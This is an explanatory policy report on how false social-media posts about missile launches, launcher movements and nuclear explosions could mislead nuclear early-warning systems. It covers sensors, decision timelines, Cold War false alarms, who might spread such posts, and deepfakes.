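# False Social-Media Reports of Missile Movements and Launches in Nuclear Early Warning

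## How does nuclear early warning work, and where could a social-media post enter?

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of sensors, assessment centres and communication links that a state uses to detect a nuclear missile attack and alert its leaders. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their warning capabilities range from a worldwide network of satellites and radars in the United States to no long-range sensors in North Korea. Warning gives leaders a chance to protect their forces, or to retaliate before incoming warheads destroy their missiles. A missile takes only about half an hour to travel between continents, so the people who assess and act on a warning have only minutes, and a mistaken warning could lead a state to start a nuclear war in the belief that it is retaliating.

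People now post reports of missile launchers on the road, launches and explosions on social media, sometimes within seconds of the event. Some of these reports are false, meaning that they describe a military event that did not happen. A false report may be an invention, an old video with a new label or an honest mistake. In October 2018 four organisations, including the Nautilus Institute and a Stanford University project, held a workshop on how such posts might affect nuclear warning. Their published account, Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), divides the path to a decision into early warning, assessment, alerting and the leader's choice.

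### What the sensors measure

In the United States, early warning begins with infrared satellites that detect heat from a ballistic missile's exhaust while its engines burn, during the first four to seven minutes of flight. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a Russian launch is detected about one minute after lift-off. The satellites transmit the data at once to several warning teams, including those at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces.

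An infrared sensor detects heat but cannot identify its source, so sunlight glinting off clouds or an accidental explosion can resemble a launch. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated a run of false alarms, described the resulting trade-off between detecting every missile and not swamping operators with signals from other heat sources.

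Long-range radars measure the echo of radio waves off a solid object, and computers use successive echoes to work out the object's track and where it will come down. Radar evidence arrives later because the object must first rise above the radar's horizon. This takes ten to fifteen minutes after launch for missiles fired from Russian soil, by Blair's timeline, but only minutes for missiles fired from submarines near the coast. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, according to Hayes's (2026) *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, a close reading of a partly redacted STRATCOM document from 2011. Radars can also produce false alarms. In 1960 the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

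A third kind of sensor, also on satellites, detects the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* lists these detectors with the radars and infrared satellites as the elements of attack warning. They cannot detect an attack until a weapon has exploded, but they are useful for checking whether a nuclear explosion has really happened. Hayes notes that STRATCOM's instruction requires officers to assess every detonation separately, whatever they concluded about earlier ones.

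A social-media post does not alter infrared or radar measurements, so any influence it has must come through the people and software that interpret them, or through leaders who see the post themselves.

### From a detection to a warning

The 2011 instruction divides the warning officers' work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or an explosion from background aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the event's direction and location whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer link or voice. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes much of the present system as semi-automatic, with human operators still interpreting the data. Missile warning is one part of American nuclear command, control and communications,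 which comprises 250 separate systems according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress.

When officers cannot dismiss an event, the command centres confer. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference. A missile display conference connects the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by 1980. In *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) knew of none in the decades after.

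The main safeguard in this process is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should both show an attack before anyone believes it. Both can be wrong about the same attack only if two unrelated errors coincide. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, may fool an infrared detector, but it returns no radar echo. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit may fool a radar, but infrared detectors would see no exhaust plume at a launch site.

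A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the satellites produce a worrying false indication 150 times a year and the radars ten times a year, and that each lasts 3.5 minutes, which is the average Barrett and colleagues assumed for resolving a missile display conference. If the errors are independent, the expected number of overlaps in a year is the product of the two rates and the sum of the two durations, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year:

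150 × 10 × (3.5 + 3.5) / 525,600 ≈ 0.02

That is one overlap in fifty years, and in most overlaps the two sensors would disagree about where the missiles came from and where they were going. The rates are only illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on the sensors' errors being independent, which errors with a common cause are not. A RAND paper hosted by Russia Matters describes two gaps in the two-sensor check. A fault can arise outside the sensors, for instance in a computer that relays their data, or a real event, such as the flight of a nuclear missile converted to carry a conventional warhead, can look like an attack to both sensors. Technology for Global Security adds that when two independent systems raise alarms together, officers may need more time to sort them out than they have.

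### How many minutes there are

In the workshop's account of an attack on the United States, the first explosions could come 10 to 15 minutes after launch if the missiles are fired from nearby, and after about 30 minutes if they come from another continent. Before the United States can respond, satellites must detect the launch, radars must check it, officers must assess it and brief the president, and the president must decide. These steps take at least 13 minutes, and more probably 15. Ordering and launching a response takes another four to eight minutes.

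Blair's timeline, published nine months later, breaks the intercontinental case into steps.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
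| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order and send the launch signal |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The two agree fairly well, though Blair put the decision two minutes later, at about minute 17, and allowed five more minutes before the first missile launch. RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts only the launch process and gives two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones.

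Estimates of the president's decision time vary more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts expect it to be less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. Barrett and colleagues, using older estimates, took about 15 minutes as the most likely figure for an attack with land-based missiles. Much of the variation seems to come from different starting points. On Blair's timeline, a president who starts deliberating at the end of the STRATCOM briefing has seven minutes, but one who waits for radar confirmation may have only two. The briefing comes before that confirmation, when the infrared satellites may be the only sensors to have shown anything.

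A warhead from a nearby submarine may land in ten or fifteen minutes, but it takes thirteen minutes to reach a decision and four more to launch a response, or seventeen in total. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely time available for a decision in that case at practically zero.

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. US officials use the term "launch under attack". Land-based missiles sit in silos at known positions, so a president who waits may lose them. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 already treated firing on warning as the best military response to a strike on the silos, and the option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A president does not have to use it. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing after the first Russian warheads have landed,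 so retaliation would remain possible. But a president cannot take back a launch order if the warning proves false.

### Warning before any launch

Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has started, while strategic warning is evidence that one is being prepared, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases. STRATCOM's instruction describes strategic warning as a notice that hostilities may be imminent, which would probably come from intelligence sources minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand. Evidence for strategic warning is closer to what people post on social media than satellite infrared data is, because anyone beside a road can film a convoy of missile launchers, or claim to have filmed one.

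Strategic warning can change how officers treat a sensor alarm. According to an older book by Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair recognized the danger that a tense crisis could supply one indication and a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the other. In a crisis, NORAD might also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, on the theory that saboteurs had disabled it.

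This is Cold War practice, and today's rules may differ. If anything like it survives, a false report would only have to help persuade intelligence officers that an enemy was preparing to attack, and would not have to imitate a satellite or a radar. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects adversaries to try something like this, and mentions AI-written disinformation designed to manipulate the indicators behind strategic warning.

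### False alarms are ordinary

Warning officers routinely deal with false indications. Technology for Global Security counts 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, almost three a week, each of which led to a missile display conference. That figure must exclude routine conferences, since Hart and Goldwater found 1,544 of those in 1979 alone, plus 78 called to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Very few escalated to threat assessment conferences, of which there were four in 1979 and 1980. One followed a Soviet training launch of four real missiles. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* documents another in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile.

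On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a mass attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says satellite data exposed the error after six minutes and blames a technician who loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive calls that version a distortion. Attack-simulation software in use for a computer test had somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's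 commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

In June 1980 a failed 46-cent chip caused a similar false alarm. NORAD continuously sent the other command centres a test message that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command centres saw different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June the error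 came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In September 1983, the sensors of a new Soviet satellite system falsely signalled an attack by five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five, and he knew that the system was barely tested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that sunlight passing through clouds had caused the alarm.

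A false post has more in common with the American cases. In those cases, bad information entered the system after the sensors, and officers exposed it by checking what the sensors had measured. A warning centre that can make the same check has a strong defence against a post claiming a launch. The defence was incomplete even then, because engines started and aircraft took off before officers had finished checking, and the other side can see such movements. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack and set off a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule this out. Petrov had less evidence to check, and he reasoned from his beliefs about what a real attack would look like, which outside information can change.

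There are more missile events today. Hayes cites six to twenty missile detections in a quiet shift at the main US satellite ground station, compared with hundreds of firings a day in recent wars, though no public count shows how many of these now lead to a conference. The standard for short-range missile warnings is also looser, because commanders in a war zone accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The same satellites supply both these warnings and the strategic ones.

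### States with fewer sensors

The American system is the most developed, and the ways other countries' systems differ from it affect how much a post could matter. Russia has both satellites and radars, but statements about its procedures collected by Barrett and colleagues suggest that it does not always require data from both. Radar data alone can support a "missile attack" signal, with stricter criteria and longer tracking, and Russia may give the satellite signal less weight in a crisis.

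China has only recently built comparable equipment. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe large radars and infrared satellites meant to allow a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. They think China probably has no firm rule of dual phenomenology, though they admit the evidence is thin. Chinese military researchers have shown more interest in software that quickly combines the output of many sensors into a single assessment. That assessment can be more accurate than any one sensor, but an officer receiving it may not be able to tell whether infrared and radar each detected the missile separately.

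Technology for Global Security suggests that North Korea's first sign of missiles or bombers heading for Pyongyang might come from Twitter or Facebook. This is conjecture about a secretive government, but it is reasonable, because a state with no radar tracks to consult has less information to weigh against public reports and finds false ones harder to disprove. A state that cannot detect a launch cannot launch on warning in the strict sense, but it might act earlier, on signs that an attack is coming, which are the kind of evidence that posts can most easily imitate. The workshop considered the pressure to use weapons before losing them more extreme for North Korea, and between India and Pakistan, than for the United States.

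### Four points of entry

The workshop's participants assumed that posts matter only at the margin. In their account a post might tip an assessment from "no attack" to "possible attack" when other evidence already leaned that way, and no commander would launch on the strength of posts alone. They called this a working hypothesis and conceded that it might be wrong. There are four places in the chain where a post could have such an effect:

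- An officer or analyst may see it on a screen at work, as could happen at STRATCOM, where, according to Technology for Global Security, Twitter feeds run on the command centre's monitors beside imagery of missile trajectories.
- Software that merges sources may absorb the post, or an intelligence report that relies on it, if tools like the one the Pentagon plans for combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data also read public material.
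- A public alert system may issue or repeat a false alarm, which then reaches other people, including foreign warning officers, with a government's authority behind it.
- A leader may read the post on a phone, before the officers who could check it have said anything.

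## Which false reports would be most dangerous, and who might spread them?

The October 2018 workshop was the first detailed attempt to work out which posts could mislead a nuclear warning system. The Nautilus Institute, a research group concerned with security in Asia, convened it with Stanford's Preventive Defense Project and Technology for Global Security, a non-profit organisation. They were responding to what Technology for Global Security counted as six episodes in the Asia-Pacific, between August 2017 and January 2018, in which social media played a part in a conflict that could have turned nuclear. The participants included researchers on online extremism, emergency workers and social-media practitioners. In small groups, they wrote fictional crises set in 2021 and then looked for ways to stop each one. Because the crises are invented, they can help trace how a post might do harm,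 but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

### Three classes of post

The participants sorted posts into statements by prominent people, field reports on nuclear forces, and false alarms that make a state look jumpy and ready for war.

Sensors cannot check a president's or celebrity's statement about somebody's intentions. In December 2017 Elon Musk joked that the trail of a rocket was a "nuclear alien UFO from North Korea". Hayes (2018), in *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, pointed out that everyone important in North Korea's rocket business works for Kim Jong Un. Analysts in Pyongyang might assume that Musk, whose company launches American spy satellites, works for the US president in the same way, and read the joke as an official message. This is a guess, since outsiders cannot interview those analysts, and there is some evidence against it.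 *Mean Tweets*, a summary of early findings from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most tweets as "cheap talk" that people interpret through what they already believe. Such posts could still be dangerous in a crisis, when people may already believe that the other side is about to attack.

False alarms create danger less directly. If people in one country panic about an incoming missile, a rival may conclude that the country's warning operators are nervous, or that its government is preparing for war. Hayes thought the most dangerous of four false alarms in 2017 and early 2018 was a fake order to evacuate American military families from South Korea, even though the others included alerts of missile attack. North Korean analysts probably treat such an evacuation as a sign that the United States is preparing to strike, and no infrared satellite or radar could have shown the order to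 be false.

Denials do not necessarily help. Hayes imagined a warning officer who sees a sudden wave of posts insisting that no attack is under way and reasonably wonders why so many people are saying so.

Field reports describe physical events, so in principle a sensor can confirm or refute them. The workshop's examples were missile movements, live streams of launches, and possible detonations.

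| Reported event | What a real one leaves behind | What can check it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers leaving base | Vehicles on roads, radio traffic | Imaging and radar satellites, aircraft, intercepted communications | Minutes if a sensor is already watching the place, otherwise perhaps hours |
| Missile launch | Exhaust heat, then an object in flight | Infrared satellites, then radars | About one minute to detect and four to report; ten to fifteen for radar at intercontinental range |
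| Nuclear explosion | Flash, radiation, heat, ground shaking | Detonation detectors on satellites, infrared satellites, seismometers | Seconds for the flash to register, minutes for seismic waves to arrive |

### A streamed launch

A video of a launch is the most alarming of these reports and, for a state with good satellites, one of the easiest to refute. Infrared warning satellites monitor continuously for launches. If a post shows a missile leaving a particular base and the satellites covering that base have recorded no plume, the post is almost certainly wrong, unless the satellites have failed or the missile is still below thick cloud.

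The United States is no longer the only country that can make this check quickly. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's latest report on Chinese forces, writes that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. A fake stream would have to find an audience and reach a decision-maker before the alert did, which seems hard, though not impossible if a leader sees the stream directly on a phone.

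A false report takes longer to check when it misdescribes a real launch. States test missiles and companies launch rockets in view of millions of people. Hayes mentions an American Trident missile test that set off a panic online. Satellites confirm that there was a launch, so officers must work out where the missile or rocket is heading before they can dismiss the claim that it is an attack.

In one of the workshop's scenarios, a lack of social-media posts is a reason to doubt a sensor. During a war over Taiwan, a US satellite reports two missiles rising from China. The CIA tells the president that nobody in China has posted about them, although millions of people with smartphones live under the flight path. It cannot tell whether censors have removed the posts or the satellite is wrong. A fake video of the launch would remove this reason for doubt. A fake video is therefore probably most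 dangerous when a sensor is already wrong, though somebody outside the warning system would not normally know when that was.

### A reported explosion

A nuclear explosion is even harder to fake. Light from a real one would reach a satellite in a fraction of a second. The fastest seismic waves travel at roughly eight kilometres a second, so a station 1,000 kilometres away would register a large explosion at ground level after about two minutes, though explosions high in the air shake the ground less. If the post names a city, officials can also call someone there.

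False reports about real explosions are harder to disprove. According to The War Zone, US infrared warning satellites detected the blast that destroyed a Ukrainian dam in June 2023. A large conventional explosion can therefore leave a heat signal that seems to support a post calling it nuclear, and officers would need the detonation detectors to determine whether it was.

Even after a nuclear explosion is confirmed, false reports could spread about who caused it. In the workshop's scenario of a crisis between NATO and Russia, the Islamic State explodes a small nuclear device in Syria without claiming responsibility. People blame the United States, Russia and terrorists, and nobody can account for all of the roughly 50 American bombs stored at a base in Turkey. The satellites would have detected the flash, but nobody could tell from the flash whose bomb it was.

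### Launchers on the road

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large vehicles so that an enemy cannot be sure of destroying them. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an enemy that could locate these launchers could target them in a first strike. A government that expects war therefore has a reason to move them out of their bases, so a report that many have left could look like preparation for war. Such a report is also much harder to disprove than a report of a launch, because the vehicles are built and operated to avoid being found.

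An imaging satellite in low orbit can see a given road only briefly on each pass. A sample research proposal published with the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that analysts have paid too little attention to the gaps in coverage between passes, since a launcher can travel tens of kilometres in tens of minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher out of sight for half an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is four times as large. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which narrows the search, but some roads run through forests and tunnels that can hide them.

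Crews can hide a vehicle even from satellites. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told Coda Story that the Russians cover their mobile missiles with camouflage netting when they stop, use lasers on the vehicles to blind satellites when they move, and put out decoys. A launcher in a photograph may therefore be a decoy, and a photograph of an empty road doesn't show that no launcher has been there. Looking at the garrison is quicker, but vehicles may be parked under a roof, so a quiet garrison can look the same whether they are there or not.

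The US military is getting better at tracking moving vehicles, which until recently it did mainly with radars on aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to 'enable' GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025) reported that the first satellites built specifically for the job would not launch until 2028, though others already in orbit could help. In 2026 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, confirmed that its network of several hundred already supports the tracking of moving ground targets (Machi, 2026, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). By September the US Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space (Aviation Week, *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*). None of these announcements gives the length of the gaps in coverage, which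 is the most important figure here.

The 2026 war with Iran offers a practical but messy test. American and Israeli aircraft hunted Iranian launchers every day, over a country that had lost most of its air defences. After the first weeks, Israeli officers said they had destroyed about two-thirds of the launchers, but that figure had barely changed during a week of heavy strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). In April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that roughly half were intact. Israeli officials said about a quarter were still operational, not counting buried launchers, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. A later US assessment, reported by Israel National News, estimated that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers.

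Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things, and some launchers survived because Iran had spent decades digging tunnels, as Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* points out. The figures therefore depend on more than how well the launchers were tracked. Still, two governments with excellent intelligence and aircraft overhead could not agree on how many launchers were left. A state watching Russia or China in a crisis would have to search a larger area without aircraft overhead.

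Specialists disagree about how easy mobile missile launchers will be to track. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could follow China's launchers persistently. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that radar and optical satellites together can now track launchers over wider areas, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) warns that the combination of many sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may put mobile nuclear forces at risk. Both views could be partly right. With the satellites of 2026, the United States can probably check a claim about one named road fairly soon, but showing that no launcher has moved anywhere in a large country is much harder.

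### Is the slow check the dangerous one?

All this suggests that a false report of launchers moving is the most dangerous of the three, because it can stand for hours. A rough calculation shows how much the duration could matter. Take the illustrative rate of 150 worrying satellite indications a year, each lasting 3.5 minutes, and suppose that ten false reports a year attract serious attention at random times. If officers can refute each report in ten minutes, as they might with a launch, the expected number of overlaps per year between a false report and a false satellite indication is:

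150 × 10 × (3.5 + 10) / 525,600 ≈ 0.04

That is about one in 26 years. If each report stands for six hours, as a launcher report might, the result is:

150 × 10 × (3.5 + 360) / 525,600 ≈ 1.04

or about one a year. The rates are guesses, and most overlaps would be harmless because the post and the satellite would concern different countries. On the other hand, false reports do not arrive at random. They cluster in crises, which is also when officers are least willing to dismiss an alarm.

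The danger of a false report depends on what it implies as well as on its duration. A launch report, if true, means that missiles are on their way. Even a true movement report is weak evidence of an attack, because launchers leave their bases for exercises and a government that fears being attacked will move them for safety. An officer who believes a movement report has reason to watch more closely and perhaps to recommend a higher alert, but not to advise retaliation against an attack that has not begun.

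A launcher report is persuasive because real but ambiguous evidence may seem to support it. In the Taiwan scenario, a rumour spreads across China that Chinese missile forces are preparing a nuclear strike. American open-source analysts, who work from public material, tell STRATCOM that the rumour may have some basis, since others have intercepted firing orders and seen launchers dispersing into tunnels. Those signs are real, but they do not show whether the missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads, because China in this scenario uses one communications system for both, and only the rumour indicates that the warheads are nuclear.

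The ranking also depends on which state is reading the reports. Hayes expected the United States to compare a surge of posts with its own sensors almost immediately and, if they disagreed, to dismiss the posts as "some local weirdness". A state whose radars barely reach past its own borders may be unable to make that check. Hayes thought that if such a state read in a tense week that missiles were rising from the American Midwest, it might put its forces on alert or even consider firing first to limit the damage. A false launch report may be the most dangerous kind for that state, because it is extremely serious and impossible to check quickly. The launcher report ranks first only for states whose satellites are good enough to rule out the other two.

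Better tracking would let the watching state refute a false report of movement sooner, but it would also give the state that owns the launchers more reason to fear losing them. In the Taiwan scenario, Chinese commanders press for an early strike partly because they think AI has made it possible to find their mobile missiles.

### States with something to hide or exaggerate

One reason a government might put out false reports about its own forces is to hide a real movement. It could circulate old pictures of quiet garrisons, or release so many contradictory sightings that nobody can pick out the true ones. Hayes warned that a state could start a storm of posts denying an attack while it was launching one.

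A government may also want to look more dangerous than it is. A leader who hopes to frighten a rival into backing down might welcome a fake video of launchers leaving base. This bluff is risky because the rival may raise its own alert, and a state that has launchers can usually make a more convincing threat by moving some of them. A fake video is most useful to a government that wants to frighten a rival without moving its launchers, or that wants to be able to deny the report later.

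### Third parties and catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two other states. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that the idea of catalytic nuclear war deserves another look. A terrorist group is unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon, but it might use false information to induce someone else to use one. Johnson describes a "double-sided" version in which the third party deceives both states, so that each blames the other. One of the workshop's scenarios works the same way, with the Islamic State simultaneously spreading rumours that Russia is about to invade the Baltic states and that the Americans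 are about to attack Russian forces in Kaliningrad.

In one of Johnson's fictional cases, set during a period of tension, a third party floods social media and open-source mapping platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state's mobile launchers moving suspiciously. The rival state cannot tell whether the data are genuine, its military commanders press for a response, and it launches what it believes to be a pre-emptive strike.

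A false report that a rival is moving its missile launchers is more likely to make a state put its own forces on alert than to make it strike first. A first strike is meant to destroy missiles before they can fire, which requires knowing where they are. A state that cannot find the launchers well enough to expose the false report probably cannot find them well enough to destroy them, and a failed strike would bring on the retaliation it feared. Leaders in a panic may not reason this way, and they could attack command centres instead. If the state goes on alert, its rival would see real launchers moving on satellite images and might respond in kind. The alert could then continue even after the original post was exposed, because each side would be worried about the other's real movements.

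Johnson also considers better outcomes: software could identify the images as fake, or the accused state could privately reassure its rival. Such reassurance might well fail when both governments already expect the worst of each other.

### Hoaxers and honest witnesses

Some people would spread a false report with no strategic aim. A hoaxer may want attention or advertising money, or may just want to see what happens, and may not think about who else is reading. In 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received text messages warning of toxic fumes from a chemical plant explosion that had not happened. Fake Twitter accounts spread the story, and edited screenshots appeared to show CNN covering it. According to Technology for Global Security, whoever was behind the hoax had also built working copies of television stations' websites. The same techniques could be used to spread a false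 report about a missile.

Honest mistakes may well be more common than deliberate lies, though nobody has counted. A rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile to someone who has never seen either. A long military vehicle under a tarpaulin could be carrying many things besides a nuclear missile. In the workshop's India-Pakistan crisis scenario, the Pakistani prime minister asks every citizen to watch the sky day and night and to report intruders on social media at once. Such an appeal would produce many false sightings from people trying to help.

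An honest witness who is mistaken can be harder to discount than a liar. The witness's social-media account is old, they live in the right place, and their photograph shows a real vehicle on a real road, so checks on the poster and the file would find nothing wrong, even though the witness misunderstood what they saw. A sincere error can do the same damage as a deliberate falsehood. Motive matters a good deal to a government deciding how to respond, but a warning officer with a few minutes has little chance of establishing it.

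### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI has made false pictures, video and audio much cheaper to produce. Anyone can now make a clip in minutes, for little or no money, that would once have needed actors, equipment or a skilled editor, and one person can make many. In 2021 Johnson expected the tools to become better, cheaper and more widely available until people struggled to tell real material from false.

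The added danger from AI is easy to overstate. The Louisiana hoax needed no AI, and the fake evacuation order was a text message. Johnson also cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends largely on what they already believe, so they can accept even images that are easy to debunk. An old video with a new caption may be enough to convince someone who expects an attack.

Volume probably matters more than realism. Several matching videos of one event used to suggest several witnesses, but AI fabrication tools have made that inference much weaker. A small group could reach a chosen audience even before these tools existed. In a study presented at the workshop, 1,631 of Twitter's 313 million accounts sent more than two-thirds of the antisemitic tweets aimed at journalists. The tools give such a group more to send, and each item still takes somebody time to check. Geist described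 deception as a "trivial statistical prediction task" for AI and recognising it as a very difficult problem of reasoning under uncertainty.

Forged satellite images are a newer worry. People tend to trust satellite images more than shaky phone videos, and until recently few people could forge one well. Coda Story describes a 2021 paper on simulated satellite images. It also reports that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory made images showing nonexistent vegetation, and signs of drought where water levels were normal. Someone could in theory fake missile launchers the same way. A forged image on social media would not fool a government that has its own satellite over the same spot, but it might well persuade one that buys its images or finds them online.

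Good fakes also make real images less convincing. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations at American University, described to Coda Story an analyst who has sound data but cannot trust any conclusion drawn from them, because the analyst assumes the adversary would have faked them. This distrust removes one of the few quick remedies for a rumour about launchers. If the accused government published pictures of its launchers parked at their base, its rival might not believe them.

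## Do warning centres and their software read social media?

How often a warning centre's staff or software read social-media posts is secret, and much of what people write about it is assumption. The public record is mainly one unsourced sentence about the screens at STRATCOM, some published plans for software, and press accounts of a serious mistake an intelligence analyst made with a chatbot in 2026.

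### The screens at Strategic Command

The claim that STRATCOM's monitors show Twitter feeds beside missile trajectories comes from a single sentence by Technology for Global Security, which gives no source and acknowledges that outsiders don't know what role the feeds play in threat assessment. The workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the information may have come from someone who had seen the monitors. STRATCOM does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim. Even if it was accurate in 2018, the monitors may show something else now.

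Command centres have ordinary reasons to follow the news, such as knowing which rumours they will have to answer, so a feed on the wall is not necessarily used in assessments. The worry is that a duty officer with an ambiguous infrared signal on one screen will see posts about a launch on another. Technology for Global Security also states that people who monitor the warning sensors watch social media and could judge a post serious enough to start an assessment. But that passage defines terms for the workshop's fictional crises, and reads more like a premise than an observation.

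Dumbacher (2025), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a more recent account in the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*. She writes that if the warning system detected a threat, US officials would try to verify it with both classified and unclassified sources. She says they might check satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, and social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground. She cites no procedure or official for this.

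Her account is plausible only for some stages of a warning. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their report, which is hardly enough to find relevant posts, let alone check them. The advisers who join the conference afterwards have a little longer, and some may already have seen posts on their phones. Dumbacher points out that officers, civil servants and political appointees all help decide what information to pass to their superiors and how to present it. In a crisis that builds over days, they would have plenty of time to read posts about troop movements and form a view of the enemy's intentions.

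The workshop left open whether warning systems should read social media at all. One argument for ignoring it is that each extra report requires another assessment, which could be mistaken. That argument is strongest for the United States, which has good sensors. A state with hardly any sensors would lose one of its few sources of early information by ignoring social media.

### Software that merges public and secret material

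Project Maven, probably the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began as a pilot project with technology companies to interpret drone and satellite footage. Military leaders say it has greatly reduced the time needed to find and strike targets, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Finding targets is a different task from judging whether a missile attack has begun, and there is no clear public link between Maven and missile warning.

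Military AI can still pass on bad information in a conventional war. Agahi's example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. She attributes it to reliance on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials, described by Newsweek in November, blamed over-reliance on AI but also outdated intelligence and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India.

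A call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has a more direct link to missile warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as AI that can cut through the confusion of missile defence. The call, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond.

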